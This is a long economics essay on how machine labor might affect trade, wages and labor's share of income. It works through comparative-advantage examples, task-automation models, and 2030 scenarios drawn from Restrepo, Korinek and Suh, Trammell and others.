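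Manufacturing data also show that relative productivity helps predict what countries export but accounts for little of their gains from trade. *What Goods Do Countries Trade?* (Costinot, Donaldson and Komunjer, 2010) estimates from 1997 data that being 1 percent more productive in an industry raises a country's exports in that industry by about 6.5 percent, other things equal. Yet removing countries' relative productivity differences between industries would reduce the total gains from trade by only 5.5 percent on average.

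Comparative advantage seems to be a reliable guide to who sells what, but a much weaker guide to living standards. Its logic should carry over to machine labor, because it requires only that people and machines face different trade-offs and that neither has unlimited capacity.

### The gravity equation

The gravity equation has the same form as Newton's law of gravitation:

trade between A and B = G × (size of A × size of B) / distance^θ

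Size usually means GDP, G is a constant, and θ measures how quickly trade falls with distance. *The Puzzling Persistence of the Distance Effect on Bilateral Trade* (Disdier and Head, 2008) collects 1,467 estimates of θ from 103 papers. The estimates average about 0.9, which means that doubling the distance between two countries cuts their trade by roughly 46 percent.

Disdier and Head found that the effect of distance on trade rose around the middle of the 20th century and has stayed high, despite container ships and cheap phone calls. A thesis by Dhanani extended their collection to 2,700 estimates from 197 studies and also found no decline, with recent estimates mostly between 0.6 and 1.0.

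The pattern also appears in trade from the 19th century BCE. In 2019, Gojko Barjamovic, Thomas Chaney and colleagues fitted a gravity equation to Assyrian merchants' records on about 12,000 clay tablets. They used it to estimate where lost cities had stood, and many of the estimates agreed with locations historians had proposed on other grounds.

Almost no other regularity in economics has held up as well as gravity through changes that should have broken it. Its cause is less settled. Freight costs look too small to explain the whole effect of distance on trade, and economists have also suggested differences in taste, poor information about distant sellers, and the difficulty of enforcing contracts. AI agents could reduce the last two by translating, searching and negotiating, but heavy goods such as steel would still be costly to ship. Services that machines deliver over a network might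 depend much less on distance than goods do.

Even if the equation holds, it mostly predicts where trade goes. G can rise or fall for everyone at once, so the same θ is compatible both with a world that trades ten times as much and with one where local robots make nearly everything and long-distance trade shrinks.

### A person trades with a better machine

Suppose an AI system can write 20 programs or teach 4 lessons in an hour of computing. A person can write 1 program or teach 2 lessons in an hour, and the lessons are equally good. The AI system is faster at both, but it could write 5 programs in the time it takes to teach one lesson. The person could write only half a program in the time they take to teach one, so the person has the comparative advantage in teaching.

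The machine's owner has 10 hours of computing a day, and the person works 8 hours. Each side wants 8 lessons a day and as many programs as possible. Without trade, the person spends 4 hours teaching and 4 writing programs, while the machine spends 2 hours teaching and 8 writing programs. With trade, the person only teaches, the machine only writes programs, and the person sells the owner 8 lessons for 2 programs each.

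| | Programs without trade | Programs with trade | Lessons in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| Machine's owner | 160 | 184 | 8 |

Both sides gain, although the machine is twenty times as good as the person at writing programs and twice as good at teaching. A lesson can trade for anywhere between half a program and 5 programs. Below that range the person would rather write programs, and above it the owner would rather have the machine teach.

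More computing power helps the person at first. One person can teach only 16 lessons a day, so once customers want more, machines start teaching too. The price of a lesson then rises to 5 programs, the number a machine could write in the time it takes to teach one lesson. The person now earns 10 programs an hour, compared with the one program an hour they could write working alone. Further growth in computing power doesn't raise this pay, because machines can always supply another lesson at the same price.

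*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) shows why machines eventually take on some of every kind of work that a growing economy can't do without. If machines did some essential tasks and left the others to people, output of the first group would keep rising while output of the second stayed fixed. Eventually it would be better to put some machines on the human tasks as well. This is consistent with Ricardo's theory, in which a very large trading partner makes both goods and its costs set their relative price, while the small partner specializes.

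The danger to the person comes from goods whose cost depends on something other than computing. An hour of the person's teaching saves half an hour of computing, so customers will pay at most half the price of an hour of computing for it. In the next table, the cost of a day's food and housing stays at $30 because it depends on land and energy that don't become cheaper.

| Price of an hour of computing | Person's hourly pay | Programs an hour's pay buys | Hours of work to pay for a day's food and housing |
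|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $50 | 10 | 0.6 |
| $10 | $5 | 10 | 6 |
| $1 | $0.50 | 10 | 60 |

The person gains from trade in every row. Even in the last, an hour's pay buys ten times as many programs as the person could write in that hour. But that row would require 60 hours of work a day, which is impossible. Comparative advantage guarantees only that trade beats working alone with the same resources, and a person with no land couldn't grow food alone either.

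Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't lose if computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. They could always set up a zone without AI and produce as they did before, so a competitive market must pay them at least that much in total. Restrepo acknowledges that this fails if production also needs land or energy, because workers in the zone would have to bid against the machine economy for them. Wages and rents combined would still rise, which helps people who own land, but a tenant with only labor to sell could end up worse off. Unlike such a tenant, Japan in 1859 had its own farmland and could in principle have gone back to isolation.

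### Noah Smith's case for well-paid human work

The best-known optimistic argument from comparative advantage comes from the economics blogger Noah Smith. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may become better than people at every task. His argument has roughly five premises:

1. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, including someone who is worse than everybody else at everything.
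2. At any given time there is only so much computing power, and people don't need it to do their own work.
3. Using AI for one task therefore means giving up its next most valuable use.
4. As AI makes society richer, its best uses become more valuable, so this cost never disappears however much AI there is.
5. AI won't take so much energy and land that people can't afford to live, either because chips run short first or because governments will intervene.

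If all five hold, employers will leave some work to people, and a rich society will pay well for it. Smith claims only that this outcome is possible and perhaps likely.

Everyone has a comparative advantage almost by definition, but very little follows from that. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a post on LessWrong, argues that comparative advantage implies nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains.

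Smith uses a medical appointment to illustrate the opportunity cost of using AI. One unit of computing produces $1,000 of value if the AI sees a patient, or $2,000 if it works as an electrical engineer. An appointment with a human doctor produces only $200. It still makes sense to send the patient to the human, because using the AI would sacrifice $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000 of medicine.

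This depends on computing staying expensive. Suppose it becomes so plentiful that the price of a unit falls to $700. A patient who pays $700 for the AI doctor gains $300, but would gain only $200 from a human doctor who charged nothing, so the human doctor gets no patients at any wage. In the teaching example, the person was slower than the machine but just as good, so there was always a price at which someone would buy. When a person's work is worse and the customer needs it only once, there may be no such price. The doctor would have to find a job where quality matters less.

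Smith answers people who expect almost free computing by arguing that demand for AI's best uses will grow along with supply, so the opportunity cost of diverting AI to lesser tasks will rise without limit. In Restrepo's model, when computing is the limiting factor, the value of an extra unit instead falls as computing expands, then levels off above zero. Using AI therefore always has an opportunity cost, as Smith argues, but that cost doesn't keep rising, and neither does the human pay that depends on it.

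### Horses, food and energy

Horses are the usual counterexample. They had a comparative advantage in pulling things, yet their numbers collapsed once motor vehicles spread. Smith attributes this to competition for scarce resources, mainly city land for stables and the time people spent looking after horses. Cars made better use of both. A comment on *What about the horses*, a post by Maxwell Tabarrok, adds that horses did well in the early railway age, when trains made their work more productive, and suffered only after engines spread to other uses. So if AI raises human wages for a time, that would be weak evidence that it will keep raising them.

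*What about the horses* followed a post in which Tabarrok had argued that advanced AI would not make human labor worthless. Two of the critics it names, Zvi Mowshowitz and Matthew Barnett, basically accepted that claim but thought human labor might still be worth less than the cost of subsistence. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes a similar point about jobs, noting that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer of them. Both sides accept Ricardo's argument, but they disagree about which row of the table we will end up in.

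A comment on *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that if AI systems can do the same work using fewer physical resources than it takes to keep a person alive, spending those resources on more AI would be more profitable. Smith accepts that this could happen if energy became the only limit on computing. He compares it to the Colorado River, where farms use most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short.

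Smith doubts that energy will be the limit, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have barely changed. This is weak support, because each new factory also produces far more computing than the last, and in the argument human pay depends on the price of computing. Machines that can build chip factories would also relax chip-specific limits sooner than the limits on land.

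Smith's appeal to government is more convincing because, unlike horses, people vote and own land. In a preface to the 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he says that his conclusion depends on limits that apply to AI but not to people, and he supports laws to stop data centers from taking too much energy and land. The argument for good wages then depends more on politics than on comparative advantage.

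Physical work may protect people's wages better. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that movement and perception, which people find easy, often take far more computing than mathematics does. If replacing an hour of a plumber's work took 50 hours of computing at $1 an hour, the plumber could still earn up to $50 an hour. People could then keep doing some essential physical jobs for a long time. This protection weakens if better software reduces the computing needed, as has happened with many other tasks.

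### The cost of handing work to a person

Ricardo's example assumes that trading is free, but employing someone takes time and paperwork. In the teaching example, each hour of human work saves half an hour of computing. If finding, instructing and insuring the person costs $2 for each hour worked, hiring them costs more than it saves once computing falls below $4 an hour, even if they work for free. Cheaper computing would also reduce the part of this cost that comes from tasks machines can do, but not a legal fee or a customer's time.

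Handoff costs also affect how work is divided within a job. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a job as a series of steps, some of which AI can do one after another without a person in between. Suppose a claims office uses AI for the first and third of three steps, and the middle step costs $3 if a person does it and $5 if AI does. If passing the claim to the person and back costs another $4, the office will use AI for all three. The paper proves that, for some costs of the neighboring steps, AI will do the middle step however large the person's advantage in it.

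### Whether machines would specialize

Copies of one AI model have the same strengths and weaknesses. Each gives up the same amount of one task to do another, so no copy has a comparative advantage and they can't gain from the kind of trade Ricardo described. Adam Smith's argument that specialization helps workers improve through practice is also weaker here, because a skill that one copy learns can be transferred to all the others.

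*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) shows how people can gain from combining different skills. In its example, coders have a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, and writers have the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills in the two tasks, which heavily penalizes a weak area. A coder alone scores 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of coders and writers scores 5. Any number of copies of a machine with a skill of 4 in both tasks scores 4, which is more than twice the score of either person alone but below the team's. However, the example allows only one type of machine, and a developer could train separate ones for coding and writing.

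Their example also turns Becker and Murphy's coordination cost into a formula for the most productive size of a firm:

best size = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

where c measures how well the members coordinate. At 0.75, the figure for the coders and writers, the best size is 6. At 0.99 it is 174, and above 1 a larger firm is always more productive, so a single giant AI firm could supply a large market. The formula gives identical copies the same benefit from dividing up work as it gives people, so it assumes an answer to the question of whether copies gain from specializing.

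Current systems seem far from that threshold. Imas and colleagues cite research in which adding agents reduced performance on sequential planning by 39 to 70 percent. They also report that OpenAI researchers think agents trained together easily settle into working independently instead of dividing the labor.

If machto-machine coordination improves, people could lose work suddenly. In one version of the example, people won't work for less than it costs to run a machine copy. All twelve specialists have jobs until machine coordination reaches about 0.85, and then all twelve lose them because all-machine firms undercut the human firms. If people will accept a quarter of that pay, the specialists in a small market keep their jobs even alongside machines that are somewhat better at everything.

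Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect cheaper coordination to make firms larger and spread them across more industries. If the same AI capabilities are useful in many industries, an economy of specialized firms could shift abruptly to a few large ones that operate in almost every industry. They add that large firms don't necessarily have the power to raise prices.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) uses a simulated gig platform, AI-Work, to study the concentration of work among agents. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains in one skill, and clients choose agents by price and reputation for that type of task. Unlike a human freelancer, an agent can hold several jobs at once. When agents can hold many, those with the best reputations take a disproportionate share of the work.

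In the simulation, work was spread much more evenly among 100 agents that acted at random when tasks required more types of skill, because different agents built reputations in different niches. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every agent gets the same amount of work and close to 1 when one agent gets all of it, was 0.70 with one type of skill and 0.24 with 64.

Chiu and colleagues also ran a market with eight language models and two simple fixed strategies, in which each agent could hold up to three jobs. No agent came close to dominating the market. The most successful model won 15 percent of it, mainly by bidding low. When the platform published winning prices, agents undercut each other and spent less time training.

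These niches exist partly because agents in AI-Work, much like people, have to learn one skill at a time. If a single model could learn all 64 skills and every copy shared its reputation, task variety would probably do little to stop it from taking most of the market.

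## Wages, productivity and labor's share of income

Comparative advantage can keep people employed even if their wages are low. Most forecasts of pay start from the observation that wages follow productivity, which combines three claims: employers pay workers their marginal product, average pay rises in step with output per worker, and the labor share (the fraction of national income paid to human workers) stays constant. Machine labor would probably not change how employers set pay, but it would make the labor share much less likely to stay constant. If the share changed, average pay would no longer rise in step with output per worker.

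### Why the labor share decides

A firm that pays a worker much less than the value she adds (her marginal product) gives its rivals a reason to hire her, and a firm that pays her more than that loses money on her. Employers with few competitors can pay less, but this changes little in what follows as long as they pay a steady fraction of the marginal product.

The link between average pay and average productivity comes from an identity:

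average wage = labor share × output per worker

Suppose output per worker is $100,000 and the labor share is 60 percent, so the average worker earns $60,000. If output per worker doubles, average pay rises to $120,000 if the labor share stays at 60 percent, but remains $60,000 if the share falls to 30 percent. Employers may be paying workers exactly their marginal product in both cases, as in the earlier example where machine workers arrived.

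The constant labor share is one of the Kaldor facts, like steady growth. Keynes called this stability "a bit of a miracle" in 1939, and economists still disagree about its cause. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor were exactly one, firms would respond to cheaper machines by using proportionally more of them, and each input would keep its share of income. But Trammell and Korinek interpret the evidence as showing an elasticity of one or below, and there is no obvious reason for it to stay at exactly one.

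Another explanation is based on what people choose to invent. The stock of capital grows with the economy, but the number of workers doesn't, so labor tends to be the scarce input. Inventions that let one person do the work of two therefore pay better than inventions that improve capital. If most inventions are of this kind and people save a steady share of income, capital and the effective amount of labor grow at the same rate. Neither becomes scarcer relative to the other, so labor's and capital's shares of income don't change.

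This explanation works only if people can't be copied. Once machines can do the work, labor is no longer scarce, and inventors gain more by making machines that build more machines. The constant share would then have little autonomy in Haavelmo's sense, however long it had lasted.

### Engels' pause

Labor's share has changed before, even when all workers were human. In 2009 the economic historian Robert Allen reported that British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Allen called this Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in 1845. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. If both series use comparable prices, the identity implies that labor's share fell by nearly a quarter of its initial value during the pause and later recovered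 most of the loss.

Allen attributes the pause to the new machines, which greatly raised demand for capital and so raised profits. Capital owners saved much of those profits, and after several decades they had built enough equipment for wages to catch up. But the length of the pause depends on the wage data. Allen used Charles Feinstein's series, while Gregory Clark's shows faster wage growth, and in the data Bouscasse and colleagues assembled, wages rose quickly after 1800.

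Even a shorter pause would matter to a forecaster. Wages in Britain did follow productivity over 120 years, but someone who started work in 1790 could have worked a whole career without seeing this happen.

### American pay and the falling labor share

In the United States, the median worker's pay has grown much more slowly than productivity since 1973. Productivity growth may still have raised pay while something else held it down. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers tested this in 2018 by checking whether pay grew faster when productivity did. Between 1973 and 2016, one extra percentage point of productivity growth went with 0.7 to 1 extra points of growth in median and average pay. For production and nonsupervisory workers, the figure was 0.4 to 0.7 points.

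So productivity growth kept raising pay while other forces lowered it. That is reassuring about the next few years of ordinary growth. It is weaker evidence about machine labor, because the ups and downs in the data came from an economy in which people were still needed for most tasks.

Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman reported in 2014 that labor's share had fallen in most countries since about 1980. How far it fell depends on the accounting. A shopkeeper's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on the shop, and statisticians have to estimate the split. Michael Elsby and colleagues attributed about a third of the published American decline to the official method of estimating it. Dongya Koh and colleagues attributed the whole decline to a change in the national accounts, which now count software, research and other intellectual property as investment. Matthew Rognlie found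 that, after subtracting depreciation, the long-run rise in capital's share came mostly from housing.

The cause is just as contested. Karabarbounis and Neiman attributed about half of the decline to cheaper equipment, which requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above one. If the elasticity is below one, cheaper equipment raises the labor share, and the decline must have come from something else, such as automation of particular tasks or firms' growing power over prices. Machine labor is in effect a very large fall in the price of equipment, so these two readings of the same forty years imply opposite effects on the labor share.

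*Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg 2026) reported that labor's share fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Output had grown by 1.7 percent with only 0.3 percent more hours of work, while pay after inflation was flat or slightly down. Other economists use 60 percent as the conventional US figure. The gap between the two figures is larger than the whole decline since 1980, so forecasters should compare labor shares only within one series.

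AI probably had little to do with the record. Gregory Daco, the economist Roytburg interviewed, credits the productivity gains to a decade of older automation, capital spending and restraint in hiring. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, also finds that productivity growth picked up mostly before generative AI spread, and that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. It finds that AI's effects on jobs were still small and mixed, with some signs of an effect among early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations. The staff expect most of the transition still to come.

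### Machines take over tasks one by one

Economists usually model that transition as machines taking over a growing range of tasks. Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, from harvesting to bookkeeping, and needs all of them. It has 100 people and 400 machines, and a machine does as much as a person on any task it can do. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so extra bookkeeping does little to make up for a smaller harvest. Machines take over any task they can do, and the people who did it crowd into the remaining tasks.

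| Tasks machines can do | Machines on each of them | People on each remaining task | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.0 | 100 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 20 | 20.0 | 1.3 | 154 | 1.51 | 98% |
| 40 | 10.0 | 1.7 | 250 | 2.25 | 90% |
| 55 | 7.3 | 2.2 | 360 | 2.62 | 73% |
| 70 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 471 | 1.99 | 42% |
| 80 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 500 | 1.00 | 20% |

Wages rise at first because the tasks that people still do are the bottleneck. With ten machines on every automated task, human work is the scarce input, and automation lets people concentrate on the tasks that still need them. Trammell and Korinek point out that automation at this stage has the same effect as making each worker more productive.

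Later, too many people share too few tasks, while the machines are spread over more and more of them. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, derive the general condition for the turning point. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a fixed number of machines, automating one more task raises wages only if

machines per automated task / people per remaining task > 2 + automated tasks / remaining tasks

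At 40 tasks the left side is 6 and the right side is about 2.7, so wages are still rising. At 70 tasks the left side is 1.7 and the right side is 4.3.

Once machines can do 80 tasks, every task has 5 workers, human or machine. People are no longer scarcer than machines, and they earn the same as a machine. Automating the last 20 tasks then changes nothing. Korinek and Suh show that when this point comes depends only on the number of machines per person, not on the elasticity. With 1,900 machines instead of 400, it would come at 95 tasks.

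Wages can fall abruptly. In one of their examples, with ten units of capital per worker and an elasticity of 0.2, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, then drop by about 85 percent. A forecaster who had watched wages rise through the first 80 percent of automation would have good statistical reason to expect them to keep rising.

### Who receives the gains

In a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, payments to workers and capital owners add up to the whole of output, so every gain in productivity has to go to one of them. For small changes,

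productivity gain = labor share × wage growth + capital share × growth in the rental price of capital

where the rental price is what a firm pays to use a machine for a year. Suppose labor's share is 60 percent and productivity rises by 3 percent. If the rental price doesn't change, wages rise by 5 percent. If it rises by 7.5 percent, capital owners take the whole gain and wages stand still. Above that, wages fall. In the table, the rental price of a machine quadruples between 55 and 80 tasks.

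A high rental price for machines gives people a reason to build more of them, which lowers the price and raises wages. The outcome therefore depends on how fast capital grows relative to automation. Korinek and Suh work out what happens when some human tasks always remain. With their simulation parameters, capital can grow by at most 18 percent a year in the long run, which gives the following results.

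| Fraction of remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run growth of wages |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 5% | 10% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 15% | 6% a year |
| More than 18% | none, after a collapse |

The row for 1 percent resembles the past century. Up to 9 percent, faster automation means faster wage growth. Above 9 percent, capital can't grow fast enough to keep up with automation, and wages grow more slowly than output, so labor's share shrinks toward zero.

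If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse no matter how much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate this with full automation after 20 years and after 5. In the faster case, wages collapse after about three years. The wage starts at 1.4 units of output and ends at 0.5, while the economy grows by 18 percent a year. In another simulation, a burst of automation is followed by a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse there too, but by around the ninth year enough capital has accumulated for wages to start rising again.

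The figure of 0.5 deserves little weight. In the forum post *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell objects that economists can't tell from today's data where wages would settle. They observe how output responds to labor now, when people and machines complement each other. Many formulas fit those observations equally well but give different wages once people and machines become interchangeable. With an elasticity of 0.5, for example, doubling both the weight on labor and the assumed efficiency of each worker changes no prediction about the present economy but quadruples the predicted wage after full automation. Korinek accepts the objection, and he and Trammell repeat it in their joint review, though they consider the initial rise in wages robust.

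### Wages capped by the cost of computing

Restrepo avoids this problem by asking what it would cost to replace a worker. Once machines can do all essential work,

wage ≤ value of a unit of computing × computing needed to do the worker's job

This is the limit on pay from the earlier examples of the teacher and the plumber. People earn exactly this limit in work that machines also do, and they specialize in whatever saves the most computing. They earn less in work that only people do, since otherwise somebody would have automated it. Restrepo thinks a good deal of such work might survive, including hospitality and live performance, because the economy can grow without more of it. This work could give people stable jobs, but not steadily rising pay.

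The cap also limits the labor share, which can't exceed the human fraction of all computing, counting brains as well as chips. Restrepo cites estimates of at least 10^16 operations per second for a brain and 10^21 for all the world's computers. At the low estimate for brains, 8 billion people have about 80,000 times as much computing as their machines, so the cap has no effect at present. If machine computing doubled every ten months, as the stock of Nvidia chips recently has, the cap would fall to 50 percent after about 14 years and 1 percent after about 19. A brain estimate a hundred times higher would add only five or six years. These dates are rough, since chip production may well slow down and better software would reduce the computing that each job takes.

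Restrepo finds that the path of wages during the transition depends on whether computing or software is the bottleneck. If computing is the bottleneck, total wages rise smoothly as firms automate each task only when they can afford to. If software is the bottleneck and computing is already plentiful, a new program can take over a task overnight, so wages move in jumps. Workers then lose their scarcity premium as soon as software can do the last task that only they could do.

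Restrepo's claim that workers as a group can't lose can be reconciled with Korinek and Suh's collapse because the two start from different places. Restrepo compares the automated economy with one that has no computing power. In the task example, wages rise from 1.00 with no machines to 2.62 and then fall back to 1.00, so they also end no lower than they began. Today's workers are somewhere in the rising phase. If they withdrew into a zone without AI, they would need to take equipment with them, and its owners could earn far more from it outside.

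### Land and the equipment people work with

The gains can go to land instead of capital. In the next table, people, machine workers and equipment are a single input, so people are completely replaceable. That input grows while land and technology stay fixed. Land starts with 5 percent of income.

| Elasticity between land and other inputs | Wage when other inputs grow 10 times | Wage when other inputs grow 100 times |
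|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52% lower | 97% lower |
| 1 | 11% lower | 21% lower |
| 2 | 3% lower | 5% lower |

Better technology doesn't necessarily raise wages in this setting. Trammell and Korinek show that with an elasticity of one, investors add machines until the return on capital falls back to the level savers require, and the wage falls back with it. Malthus reached the same result with population growth instead of machines. In a more pessimistic version of their business-as-usual simulation, Korinek and Suh assume that minerals are in fixed supply and receive 10 percent of income. Wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years workers are no longer scarcer than machines.

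Wages can rise even if machines are close, but not perfect, substitutes for people. Suppose land earns 5 percent of income and all technical progress improves machines. By Trammell and Korinek's formula, wages still rise as long as the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is below 20, which is close to perfect substitution. Economists have no data to estimate whether the elasticity would be 5 or 50.

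Wages can also fall without any land constraint, if capital stops helping people. Trammell and Korinek imagine an economy with a robots-only sector and another sector where people work with equipment. Investors divide capital between the two so that it earns the same return in both. If capital and labor each earn half of the income in the human sector, the wage works out as

wage = B / (4 × A)

where A is the output of a unit of capital in the robot sector and B is the productivity of people. Doubling the robots' productivity halves the wage, because investors stop buying trucks and offices for people and build robots instead. Wages rise only if people's productivity grows faster than the robots'. Trammell thinks economists are especially prone to overlook this, because their usual models treat all capital as one thing.

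### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Matthew Barnett, one of Maxwell Tabarrok's critics, thinks they could. The argument combines several of the results above. If machines can do any job, people are replaceable. If land, energy or ore limits the economy, extra machines lower what each worker adds, and owners keep building them until a machine only just earns its keep. In the long run the yearly wage is then roughly

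wage = price of a machine worker × (return savers require + yearly wear) + power

Korinek and Suh assume a 4 percent annual return and 10 percent annual wear. At those rates, a machine worker that costs $100,000 would cap the human wage at $14,000 a year plus the cost of power. One that costs $20,000 would cap it at $2,800 plus power, even if a person needs more than that to live.

Meanwhile, the things people need may become more expensive. In the table's middle row, when other inputs increase a hundredfold, the wage buys only 21 percent less of goods in general. But rent per acre rises 79-fold, so an hour's pay rents a hundredth as much land. That is a much more serious loss for someone who spends mostly on food and housing.

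Trammell replies that people often reach this conclusion too quickly, reasoning that no one would hire them at a decent wage when a robot does the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If nothing is in fixed supply, human pay need not fall, because a kilowatt-hour can now produce a great deal and its owner can charge a lot for it. The pessimistic conclusion holds only if returns to scale are decreasing and people are almost perfectly replaceable. A commenter on the post who had argued that wages would fall below subsistence agrees about the conditions but finds them fairly plausible.

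The land constraint is small, at least early on, which supports the optimists. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income now, and Restrepo notes that AI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land. Societies could also choose to reserve some jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests. Korinek and Suh find that with enough of these jobs, labor remains scarce and wages keep growing even when machines could do everything. This depends on how much people want to spend on such services.

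Low wages also need not mean low incomes. Trammell expects most people to live eventually on investments or redistribution, and argues that redistribution would become easier because taxing robots doesn't discourage them from working. Another commenter worries that if most income goes to a few capital owners, political power may become concentrated among them too, which would affect the welfare state. On the economics alone, wages below subsistence look possible in the long run if machine workers become very cheap and can do physical work as well as people. Even the possibility matters for people with no land, savings or claim on the state.

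### Scenarios for 2030

The question for the next few years is how quickly AI takes over office work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, runs three sets of assumptions through a task model of the American economy. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ about 62 percent of workers, and robots don't improve. People who lose cognitive jobs need time to find work elsewhere.

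| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
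| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI more than doubles productivity on the tasks it touches and does 90 percent of them without a person. GDP is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI, but total labor income is almost unchanged because labor's share is 45 percent instead of 60. Capital income is 81 percent higher. Electricians and nursing aides gain because their work now limits how much the economy can produce, at least until robots can do it.

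Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI, and the median answers implied an outcome close to the substantial scenario.

The 15 percent growth rate is a burst from automating many tasks in a short time, and the model can't show whether it would last. Hardly any of it comes from faster research. The rise in the average wage is also uncertain, because it depends on how much more capital people supply when the return goes up. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1 percent rise in the rental price brings 3 percent more capital. If it brings only 1 percent more, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 9.2 percent lower than without AI instead of 9.7 percent higher. If capital is unlimited at today's return, the wage is 30 percent higher. They add that their model omits a link between fast growth and the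 return that savers demand, and that including it could raise the return substantially. That would leave less for wages, according to the equation for dividing productivity gains.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik 2026) instead divides workers into three groups. In its model, pay falls for workers whom AI can replace, rises in line with GDP for those it can't, and rises faster than GDP for those who build AI. The model has no capital, and labor produces the AI, so under competition all income goes to workers by assumption. The results therefore bear on inequality between workers but not on labor's share.

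Current data can't yet distinguish between the scenarios. Korinek and colleagues start all three from the same position in mid-2026, and nearly all the divergence comes after 2027, so the small effects that Federal Reserve staff found are what we would expect under any of them. Employment in cognitive jobs would show how fast automation was progressing, but the return on capital would be a better indicator of average wages. In the extreme scenario, the annual return rises from 6.5 to 8.3 percent and the average wage still goes up, but in the version of that scenario where the wage falls, the return reaches 10.3 percent.

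## How spending shifts as incomes rise

Labor's share of income depends on what people buy as well as on how firms produce it. If machines make most things cheap and people spend the savings on nurses and musicians, workers could keep a large part of national income. So far, spending has shifted between sectors in two regular ways. The share spent on food falls as income rises (Engel's law), and sectors with slow productivity growth take a rising share (Baumol's cost disease).

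### Engel's law

The German statistician Ernst Engel published his law in 1857, after studying the household budgets of Belgian workers. A century later, Hendrik Houthakker checked it against about forty surveys from some thirty countries. He measured the percentage by which spending on something rises when a household's total budget rises by 1 percent, which is roughly the income elasticity of that spending. The results were similar but not equal across countries. For a country without data, he suggested elasticities of about 0.6 for food, 0.8 for housing, 1.2 for clothing and 1.6 for everything else. At 0.6, a household whose budget grows tenfold spends about four times as much on food, so a food share of 40 percent drops to 16 percent.

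Engel's law still holds. US Department of Agriculture figures for 2022 show that the poorest fifth of households spent 31 percent of their after-tax income on food and the richest fifth 8 percent. Part of the gap arises because many poor households, such as those of retired people, spend more than their income. The richest fifth spent about 3.1 times as much on food as the poorest fifth. *What will be scarce?*, Imas's essay on work after automation, puts their total spending at about 4.3 times as high. Those two ratios imply an elasticity of food spending with respect to total spending of almost 0.8, which is probably too high because richer households also have more people to feed.

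Engel's law, that households spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer, should survive machine labor better than almost any other regularity in economics. People can eat only so much, whoever or whatever grows the food, and the law held while farming went from employing about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 to less than 2 percent today. But it predicts only that food's share will fall, not what households will buy instead, and it doesn't cover what the owners of machines spend on building more of them.

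### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen studied why orchestras and theaters were always short of money. A Beethoven string quartet takes four players as long to perform as it did when he wrote it. But as factories became more productive, wages outside music rose, and orchestras had to pay musicians more to keep them. Each performance therefore became more expensive compared with manufactured goods.

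In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus (2008) tested the idea on US industries from 1948 to 2001. For each percentage point by which an industry's productivity growth lagged, its relative price rose by about one percent a year and its real output grew about three quarters of a point more slowly. Since spending is price times quantity, the industry's share of spending should have grown by about a quarter of a percent a year. Lagging industries' shares did tend to rise, but the relationship was only marginally significant, so the effect on spending is much less well established than the effect on prices.

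A higher price raises a sector's share of spending only if buyers don't cut back much. If haircuts double in price relative to everything else and people get half as many, spending on haircuts doesn't change. Baumol's disease therefore requires an elasticity of substitution below one between the output of the sector with slow productivity growth and everything else.

Oil's share of GDP rose even as oil production grew a thousandfold, according to Philip Trammell's Forethought essay *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Oil had been a lamp fuel, and then people found that they could run cars and jets on it and make plastics from it. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the share of American business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent as computing kept getting cheaper, so an economist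 extrapolating the trend in 1999 would have got the direction wrong.

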